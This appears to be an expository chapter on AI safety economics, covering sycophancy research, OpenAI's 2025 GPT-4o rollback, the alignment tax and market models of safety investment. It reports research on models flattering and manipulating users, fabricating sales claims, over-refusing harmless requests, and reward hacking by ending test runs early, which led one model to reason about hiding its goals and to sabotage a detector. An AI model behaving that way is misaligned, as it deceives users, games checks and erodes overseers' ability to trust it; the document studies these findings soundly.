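In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether people prefer flattery. They began with the behaviour of five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. When they asked factual questions and then challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it.

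To look for a cause, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's published set of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these labels. The model predicted about 71% of the choices correctly. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. All else equal, people also favoured truthful answers.

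These models are long out of date, and the analysis did not separate sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded the user's claim as well as the answer. They did this for hh-rlhf and two other sets of human choices. The gap in the table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

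| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer it. The overall gaps are small, and many come from cases where the user was right. This conclusion seems correct for human feedback in general, but it is less reassuring about commercial feedback. Chatbot Arena (since renamed LM Arena) is the dataset that looks most like the votes a company collects from its own users, and it has by far the largest gap in the column where agreement is least appropriate. Its gap also rises from 7.8 points when little is at stake to 16.3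 when a lot is. However, the Arena's two answers usually come from different models, so voters may have been choosing the better-written answer, which happened to be more agreeable.

A small preference for agreeable answers in the data can also grow in training. In hh-rlhf, the more agreeable answer won 35.5% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, with the rest tied, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. If the answers differed in nothing else, a reward model would learn those odds, and ideal reinforcement learning with β at 0.1 would raise them to the tenth power, making the agreeable answer about 35 times as likely relative to its rival as before. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives a factor of less than 3. Both figures are crude upper estimates. The dataset analysis measures what people preferred, not how a model trained on their choices would behave, so it doesn't show how much of this growth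 would occur.

The problem remains when a model does the judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an automated judge whose scoring guide stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with a guide that played down those values. The team had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Personalisation, which involves no training, had a larger effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

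Averages can also hide what happens to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

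In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. The company's account and later press reports agree on most facts but differ on some important ones.

OpenAI says that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the A/B test liked it, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results and released the update.

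Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

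OpenAI and the reporters disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that before the release, the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the channel wasn't part of the formal testing, but the employees' account makes it harder to call the launch an honest oversight.

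OpenAI finished rolling out HH on Friday 25 April. Users soon found that it would praise almost anything and competed to post the silliest examples. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed that the original prompt had told the model to match the user's "vibe" (Fortune, 2025). If he was right, some of the flattery came from that instruction rather than from the reward. OpenAI did not name the prompt as a cause in either of its accounts.

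OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would in future give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The developer Simon Willison found it "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller account of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). The second account is also more candid, because in it OpenAI admits that people made the wrong decision despite knowing of doubts. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

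The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to assess. Return rates already measure something longer-lasting than a click, and HH did well on them. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or unhappy people may use chatbots more. In either case, heavy use is poor evidence that a product is good for its users.

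The flattery continued after the rollback. OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced" responses, but this was GG, the update from late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor, and it remained the default until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of the families sued. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed and how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

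Such cases would have been hard to detect in an A/B test, even if someone had looked for them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 users would include about seven such people. That is too few to change an average noticeably, and most of them might have liked the model very much.

### Users ask for the flatterer back

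In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Stanford psychiatrists working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

Many users were furious. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) quotes complaints about "the lobotomization of GPT-4o" and "psychological paternalism". OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, later explaining that they needed time to move their work over and preferred its warmth. Futurism's *To the Curb* reports that Altman concluded each user should be able to customise the model's personality.

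In October, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that his memo told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now enjoy the benefits. One person who worked on GPT-4o recalled that it had raised daily use by a "wow" amount.

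In the text that Low reposted, OpenAI replied that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not count for too much, and that it balances this feedback against expert review and safety testing. That may well be true. If the weight on user feedback is low enough, as in the 20% row of the example, approval data improves the product without reversing any rankings. But OpenAI's accounts don't include the weights, so an outsider can't tell which row describes its training.

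OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had what people liked about GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. People briefed on the decision gave another reason in a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, saying that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the removal or about related complaints.

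The 0.1% figure is weak evidence that few people wanted a flattering model, because by then GPT-4o was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month and picked it from a submenu for every new chat. Fortune (2026) put the remaining users at about 100,000 a day, while the Journal reported that there could be hundreds of thousands. These users were very attached to the model, and OpenAI gave up whatever they would have paid to keep it, which by January 2026 was a small sacrifice. In August 2025, when demand was larger, the company had decided to keep offering the model.

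### Models trained only to win

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show what training on approval does by itself. In a cleaner experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters with different biographies, commented on both and picked one.

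El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to imitate it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, so it could learn what people liked about a message. They compared each trained model head-to-head with its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its comparisons.

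| Task and model | Gain over the original | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content rose in five of the six rows, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

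The paper's abstract makes the results sound more dramatic than they are, with a "6.3% increase in sales" next to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Nothing was sold, and the 6.3 is the number of points by which Llama beat an even split after rejection fine-tuning. The 14.0% rise comes from Llama after a different training method, text feedback, and amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. Qwen's social media disinformation rose much more, from about 17 posts to 49, but Llama's fell on the same task.

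A simulated audience can't look up a product, return it or remember being cheated. El and Zou accept that real people might punish fabrication and so weaken the effect. They tested one model on one task with people, who were shown pairs of product descriptions and chose the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result. This shows that the pitches persuade humans, but not that training on human choices would produce the same falsehoods. When El and Zou replaced the simulated audience's biographies with bare demographic profiles, misleading sales claims and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

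The experiment also rewarded only winning. In terms of the earlier example, approval had a weight of 100%, which no major developer is known to use. The result is best read as showing the direction in which approval pushes a model when nothing else in the reward counteracts it. Businesses that fine-tune a model for their own purposes may come closer to that weighting. El and Zou found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service refused their election data, but they met no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

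### Whether the fault lies in the method

Shortly after the rollback, the newsletter jasmi.news argued that GPT-4o showed a conflict between safety and product goals, and between what people say they want from an AI and what they click on. It said people were drawing the wrong lesson from the episode, since OpenAI was able to make the model less obsequious and soon did.

Reinforcement learning will push a model towards honesty about as readily as towards flattery, if the reward distinguishes between them. OpenAI used it to train both the flattering version of its model and the less flattering successor. Sharma and colleagues showed something similar on a small scale. Selecting answers with the reward model behind Claude 2 gave less truthful results than using the same reward model with a prompt asking for the truth.

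In April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company could not set a target for it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec told the model not to be sycophantic. The missing test therefore reflects the company's priorities. The training method itself is still at fault in harder cases, such as flattery subtle enough that expert judges like it too.

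If the company can set the level of flattery, its incentives strongly influence the level it chooses, which weakens the hope that better training will change those incentives. An A/B test estimates revenue within days, but harm to a vulnerable user may take months to appear, and much of it never shows up in the company's accounts. So the release rule initially favours whatever keeps people coming back, even when everyone involved means well.

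But some incentives worked against flattery. HH embarrassed OpenAI in front of its most vocal users, and the company withdrew it in three days. GG, which flattered people less conspicuously, stayed for about four months. Bad publicity and lawsuits later gave the company reasons to make the model safer, while subscribers and competition with Google gave it reasons to make the model warmer again. OpenAI could have removed more of the flattery in April by going back to a version older than GG, but it would have lost the gains in maths, science and coding that came in the same update.

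## What safety training and training for paid work cost each other

In April 2025 OpenAI accepted some flattery from a model because it was better at coding. Safety training often involves the opposite trade, in which a developer gives up performance, money or time to make a model safer. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax.

The tax can be lost accuracy, when the safer model solves fewer problems, or needless refusals, when it turns away harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The tax also includes the time and computing that the training takes. The company spends these before release, but lost accuracy and needless refusals make the product worse for as long as it is on sale.

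Most studies measure only accuracy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on a model's reasoning as

tax = max(0, score before safety training − score after)

By this definition, a model that refuses half of its users' harmless questions has a tax of zero if it still does maths as well as before. A model that improves also has a tax of zero, so the formula can't show a benefit.

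### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

Ouyang and colleagues worried about the tax because if alignment makes a model worse at some tasks, people who care about those tasks have a reason to use the unaligned one, and developers may not adopt the technique at all. When the team trained GPT-3 on human feedback, its scores fell on several public tests. The table shows scores for the largest models, which were given a few worked examples in the prompt. Each row has its own scale.

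| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading that needs counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the team's remedy, which was to add a term to the training objective:

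γ × log π(x), averaged over pretraining texts x

Here π(x) is the probability the model gives to a piece of its original training text, and γ sets the weight of the extra term. This term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text while reinforcement learning pushes it towards answers that people like. The team also tried strengthening β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. On a small model, even a β a hundred times the usual value did not undo the losses, and it greatly lowered the answers' scores from the reward model. The losses probably remained because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, which seldom look like translation tests.

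Without worked examples in the prompt, the score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the remedy raised it only to 15.2. The remedy also doubled the training time, though the extra computing was probably less than 1% of what OpenAI had used for pretraining.

These losses came from training that put helpfulness first, so they are a poor estimate of how much safety training weakens a model. They may not have cost OpenAI much revenue. Contractors liked the answers about equally with and without the remedy, which suggests that customers who wanted help with writing and brainstorming would hardly have noticed the loss, though customers who wanted translations might have. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that later work found RLHF harmed the same sorts of skills. The best remedy in that work was model merging, which combines the network's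 parameters from before and after the training, but a slight loss remained.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which makes them much better at maths and science. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects this ability. They took s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that other researchers built from Alibaba's Qwen-32B-instruct, and fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with example answers. They did this separately with two datasets: DirectRefusal, where every answer is a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal, and SafeChain, where the answers include long chains of reasoning.

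The reasoning score in the table is the average percentage correct on competition maths (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
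| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe by this measure, but worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Chance could explain some of the drop on AIME24, which has only 30 problems, but not the drop on MATH500 from 91.6 to 48.8. The data may have taught the model to stop thinking early, since the thinking was cut short in every example and none of the examples was an ordinary problem.

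SafeChain reduced performance less, but it didn't always make the model safer. On another reasoning model, LIMO32B, it lowered the GPQA score by eight points, and the harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5. On a third, DeepSeek32B, it lowered the GPQA score by only one point and the harmful score from 50.7 to 42.1.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but their experiment is too narrow to support that. They tested only one crude method, adding a small set of refusals at the end. The harmful score is also debatable. One of their examples of malicious intent is a question asking what the "f word" is in Spanish, which a translator might well need to know. Some of the safety reported in the table may therefore be needless refusals.

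The experiment shows convincingly that the computing for safety training can cost very little. Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight high-end chips, and almost all of the tax was damage to the product.

### Paying less

Huang and colleagues noticed that training on SafeChain did little damage to DeepSeek32B, and suspected that this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having each model reword the safety data before being trained on it. They kept the original wording wherever the new version rambled or commented on the task. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the average reasoning score of a smaller model, s1.1-7B, from 57.8 to 18.5, while training on the reworded data lowered it only to 48.7. The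 average on three safety tests was 96.3% with the reworded data and 99.5% with the original.

Much of the loss in the earlier experiment therefore came from making the model imitate someone else's writing. But nine points is still a large loss, and rewording helped much less with another dataset, STAR-1, where it raised the reasoning average from 40.7 to 44.1.

Sun and colleagues tried to eliminate the tax mathematically. Their method trains on safety and reasoning problems together with reinforcement learning. At each step, training computes one direction in which to change the network's parameters to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. If the two directions conflict, the method removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

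new safety direction = s − (s·r / r·r) r, whenever s·r is negative

Here s is the safety direction, r is the reasoning direction, and s·r is negative when they conflict. Suppose the network had only two parameters, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−3, 4). Then s·r is −3, and the formula changes s to (0, 4). The new step no longer pushes the first parameter the wrong way, but its length falls from 5 to 4, so protecting reasoning reduces progress on safety. This protection holds only approximately, for small steps, and only for skills that the reasoning problems represent.

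In the tests, a model with 7 billion parameters kept nearly all of its general ability, with its average score falling from 65.5 to 64.8. But its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, which could matter to a company that sells coding tools. Refusals were a larger problem than the loss of ability.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
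|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| After SAVeR² | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| After SAVeR² with harmless look-alikes added to the training | 96.1% | 22.3% |

The harmless prompts come from tests designed to make overcautious models refuse, so refusals would be much rarer in normal use. Even with the fix, though, the model refused nearly five times as many of them as before. The reasoning average of 64.8 appears to belong to the version in the middle row, because its safety scores match. If so, the model that Sun and colleagues present as free of the safety tax refused almost half of these harmless prompts.

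### Whether the tax can be negative

Some people argue that safety training can make a model more capable, so that the tax is negative. This would matter a great deal for incentives, because a company in a race might skip a safety method that lowers accuracy but would need no persuasion to adopt one that raises it. On this view, since the industry is moving ahead anyway, researchers should concentrate on finding safety methods that raise accuracy.

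An early hint of this came from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which gave models a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt lowered the coding scores of small models, probably by confusing them, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did about as well with it as without it, or slightly better. This result came from prompting, so it doesn't show that training would do as little harm to coding scores.

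InstructGPT also offers some support. RLHF lowered many of GPT-3's scores, but on one version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 28% to 76%. Truthfulness is a safety property that customers also want. Overlaps like this are the best evidence for a negative tax, and they are most likely where the unsafe behaviour also makes the product worse.

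*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) goes further, calling the tax "a design choice" and claiming that better training data eliminated it between two generations of Alibaba's small Qwen models. The evidence is a measure of how parts of the network work together, which does not show that a safer model solved as many problems or refused as few harmless requests. Two generations of a commercial model can also differ in many ways besides their data.

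Critics often object that some safety training seems to reduce a model's performance at paid work only slightly because it just hides failures. If people can't see the remaining failures, the small loss in performance is what it takes to make the model appear safe. The usual reply is that visible safety is worth having too, since a model that refuses to explain how to make anthrax is less dangerous than one that explains it to anyone who asks.

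A model's answers can be safer than its reasoning. On a test that Sun and colleagues used, DeepSeek's large reasoning model R1 gave safe answers 95% of the time, but its reasoning met the test's safety standard only 38% of the time. After their training, the reasoning passed 73% of the time, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 86.6 to 85.3. However, the training used 1,024 chips, and someone first had to build a test of the reasoning.

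### Commercial training can undo safety

Training a model for paid work can also make it less safe. In *Safety Tax*, teaching Qwen-32B-instruct to reason raised its harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4, even though nobody had trained it to be harmful. The two other reasoning models built from it also became more harmful, and the model that gained most on GPQA had the highest harmful score. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a company that sells reasoning ability should expect to repeat some of its safety training.

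Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects on a much larger scale in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a Huawei study. They tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, using about 4.6 million model calls. They found that post-training for reasoning often made models easier to talk into harmful answers, although long reasoning could also help a model recover after a bad start. Distillation, which here means training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, generally weakened safety. In the worst case, it raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's rate of unsafe responses to one set of adversarial prompts from 7.9% to 58.6%.

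The study is large, but its main weakness is that Li and colleagues compared models that companies had already released. These models differ in training data, methods and the effort their makers put into safety, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one step. The results also varied. Distillation made some models more resistant to the same kind of prompt, and a few distilled models had started as base models with no safety training to lose. The study is good evidence that later training can weaken safety, but it is less useful for estimating how often this happens. Li and colleagues recommend making safety an explicit goal at every stage of training instead of adding it at the end.

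### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

In these cases, commercial training weakened refusals learned in earlier training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, showed that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding.

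Training rewards a coding model when its program passes automatic tests, but the model can exploit flaws in how those tests run. For example, it can write a command that ends the test run early and reports success before the tests check anything. Getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

The team taught a pretrained model about such tricks, either by training it on made-up documents that described them or by mentioning them in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, deliberately chose tasks that were open to cheating, and found that the model learned to cheat, as they expected.

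At the same point in training, the model's behaviour also got worse on quite different tests, in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with fictional criminals and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, roughly half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding its real goals. In another test, it worked as a coding agent on the research project itself, helping to write a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and the detectors it produced were only 65% as effective as normal ones.

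Pretraining probably explains this. In human writing, people who cheat deliberately also tend to lie and betray others, so training that makes a model more likely to cheat may also make it more likely to show the other traits of such people.

The team next gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training, with prompts like those in a chat window. The model then behaved well on tests with new conversations similar to those in training, but continued to misbehave in agent tasks. This is a fairly natural result of the method, because RLHF raises the average reward over the prompts in its training set, and if these are all conversations, nothing directly rewards good behaviour when the model is editing files.

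Three remedies worked:

- **Preventing the cheating.** The team could stop the model from learning to hack, for instance by penalising it. A model that never learned to cheat did not develop the other problems.
- **Widening the safety training.** Adding prompts that resembled agent work extended the good behaviour to agent tasks.
- **Changing what cheating means.** The team told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75–90%. They call this inoculation prompting.

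The success of inoculation prompting supports the pretraining explanation, because the same cheating did far less harm once it no longer implied bad character. Anthropic has said it uses the technique when training Claude.

The experiment made cheating more likely than usual by teaching the model the tricks and selecting tasks where they worked. It therefore shows what can happen in commercial training but doesn't measure how often it does. The tasks were real, though. The failure of chat-style safety training is the more worrying result, because companies increasingly sell models as agents.

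### What this does to the cost of safety

The release rule counts the alignment tax in C(s), the cost of safety. The experiments suggest that the loss of quality can matter far more than what the training costs. Ten minutes of fine-tuning, which cost almost nothing, halved a model's reasoning score.

In the earlier example, a company with no rival expected to earn $71 million by spending three months on safety and $60 million by releasing at once. If the safety work also makes the model refuse good customers or write worse code, and this loses the company more than $11 million in sales, it earns more by skipping the work. Reducing the tax can therefore change the decision. How many sales a company loses depends on its customers. A firm that sells recipe suggestions may lose little from a model that is overcautious about anything resembling a weapon, while a firm that sells tools to security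 researchers could lose most of its market.

Because of the reverse effect, a company pays C more than once. Each new round of training for coding or reasoning can weaken the model's safety, and old safety results may no longer apply to the model on sale. The company therefore has to test the model again and perhaps repeat some of the safety work.

A company can also underestimate the cost by testing too narrowly. Suppose the three months of work seem to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1% in chat-style tests, but the true chance, counting agent tasks, is 4%. The company's expected accident cost is $16 million instead of $4 million, which lowers the value of waiting to $59 million. The company would have earned slightly more by releasing at once. The expected harm to outsiders is $80 million, four times the figure based on those tests. The full cost of safety in this example includes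 agent training and the tests to check it, and a rival that leaves them out will appear to have the cheaper method.

Reward hacking is a partial exception, because preventing it serves both safety and the company's interests. Customers who pay for working code do not want a program that passes its tests by cheating, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the tests that allow it. That reason is strong when customers notice the cheating. Developers have much less commercial reason to use inoculation prompting, which removes most of the wider misbehaviour but leaves the cheating in place, or to do safety training on agent tasks that customers never check.

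## What economic models predict when safety becomes cheaper

Some methods for reducing the alignment tax work, at least partly. When a company can achieve the same level of safety with less money, time or loss of performance, it can keep the savings, invest in more safety, or release a more powerful system than it would have risked before. Economists and AI researchers have built small mathematical models of this choice, with predictions ranging from a clear gain in safety to a net loss. Nobody seems to have fitted these models to data from AI companies, so they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to which predictions.

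### A market with small accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single company that provides a language model and several competing businesses that build products on it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model.

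The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and consumer demand sets the prices.

Everyone knows the earlier moves and maximises profit. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

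c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety data behind the agency's chatbot, and b/n^β is the cost of the accidents that more data would prevent. b sets how expensive those accidents are, and β sets how quickly they become rarer as data accumulates (it is unrelated to the β in RLHF). The term a covers everything else, including accidents that no amount of data would prevent. Tsoy takes the form of the formula from scaling laws, which describe how a network's errors fall as its training data grows.

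If b is 0.4 and β is 0.5, the accident term is 0.4/10, or 0.04, with 100 examples. With 400 examples it is 0.4/20, or 0.02. Halving it again takes 1,600 examples, so each halving takes four times as many examples as the last.

If safety data became half as expensive, an agency that supplies all its own data would buy about 59% more of it. Its accident term and its total spending on safety would each fall by about 21%, so the agency would take some of the benefit as safety and some as savings.

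Cheaper training at the provider may not make the finished product any safer. Each agency using the model has a target for the total amount of safety data and adds enough of its own to reach it. If the target is 400 examples and the provider's training is worth 100 to the agency, the agency adds 300. If the provider doubles its contribution to 200, the agency adds only 200, and the chatbot is as safe as before. The product becomes safer only when the provider's training is worth more than 400 examples. The provider is more likely to do that much training when many agencies use the model, because it can recover the cost from all of them.

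### Who spends too much and who too little

Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. In a market of five agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), an agency whose safety spending adds $1 to the industry's profit, before subtracting that spending, gains $2.33 while its rivals lose $1.33. With β at 0.5, each agency therefore aims for about 1.8 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

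This does not make consumers worse off. On a measure that adds consumers' benefits to the industry's profit, the five agencies invest slightly too little in safety, while eight would invest slightly too much. The measure excludes direct harm to customers from accidents. More competition does not always increase safety, because each additional rival reduces an agency's sales and therefore its incentive to invest.

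All the agencies gain from the provider's training, but the provider receives only the part of the gain that it can win in bargaining. Tsoy also assumes that general data is less useful to an agency than data about its own customers, so N of the provider's examples are worth roughly N^ρ of the agency's own. With ρ at 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's. If the provider wins half of each agency's gain, charges a flat subscription, and leaves the agencies to top up the training, it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains alone, after the provider has done the training. The agencies make up the shortfall themselves, so it costs them money but doesn't make their chatbots less safe.

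A regulator can set a minimum amount of safety data for finished products. If the minimum is below what the agencies already choose, nothing changes. If it is higher, the agencies train up to it, the provider does at least as much as before, and safety rises. A minimum for the provider's own training never reduces total safety, but the agencies do less safety training in response, so a low minimum may raise the provider's costs without making any chatbot safer. A very strict standard could lead agencies to stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market.

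Making the provider liable for accidents does not always increase safety spending. If the regulator only moves part of the existing accident costs from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and everyone trains as before. Additional penalties increase safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, they mostly shrink the business and leave less reason to invest in it.

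All these results concern frequent, low-impact errors such as insults and bad advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophes, and the formula would fit them badly because it assumes accidents are a running cost that grows with sales. A disaster might happen once and cost far more than the company could pay.

Two other assumptions make the results more optimistic. Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never makes the model less useful, though careless safety training can make it much less useful. Tsoy also assumes that AI changes the agencies' costs only slightly, so their sales barely change when the chatbot becomes safer.

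### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, are less optimistic about minimum standards. In the simplest version of their model, one company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose AI system and raises its safety from zero to a level g, at a cost of g². Another company, the specialist, then adapts the system for one use and raises its safety to a final level f, at a cost of (f − g)². The product earns revenue of f, which the two companies share.

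If the two companies split the revenue equally, each receives 0.5 for every unit of safety, and with these costs each adds 0.25, giving the product a safety level of 0.50. Halving both companies' costs would double that level to 1.

Problems start when a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than the market already delivers. The generalist can then contribute nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 alone and can just about afford to. The table shows this case and two others, calculated from the model's formulas with the same equal split.

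| Rule | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

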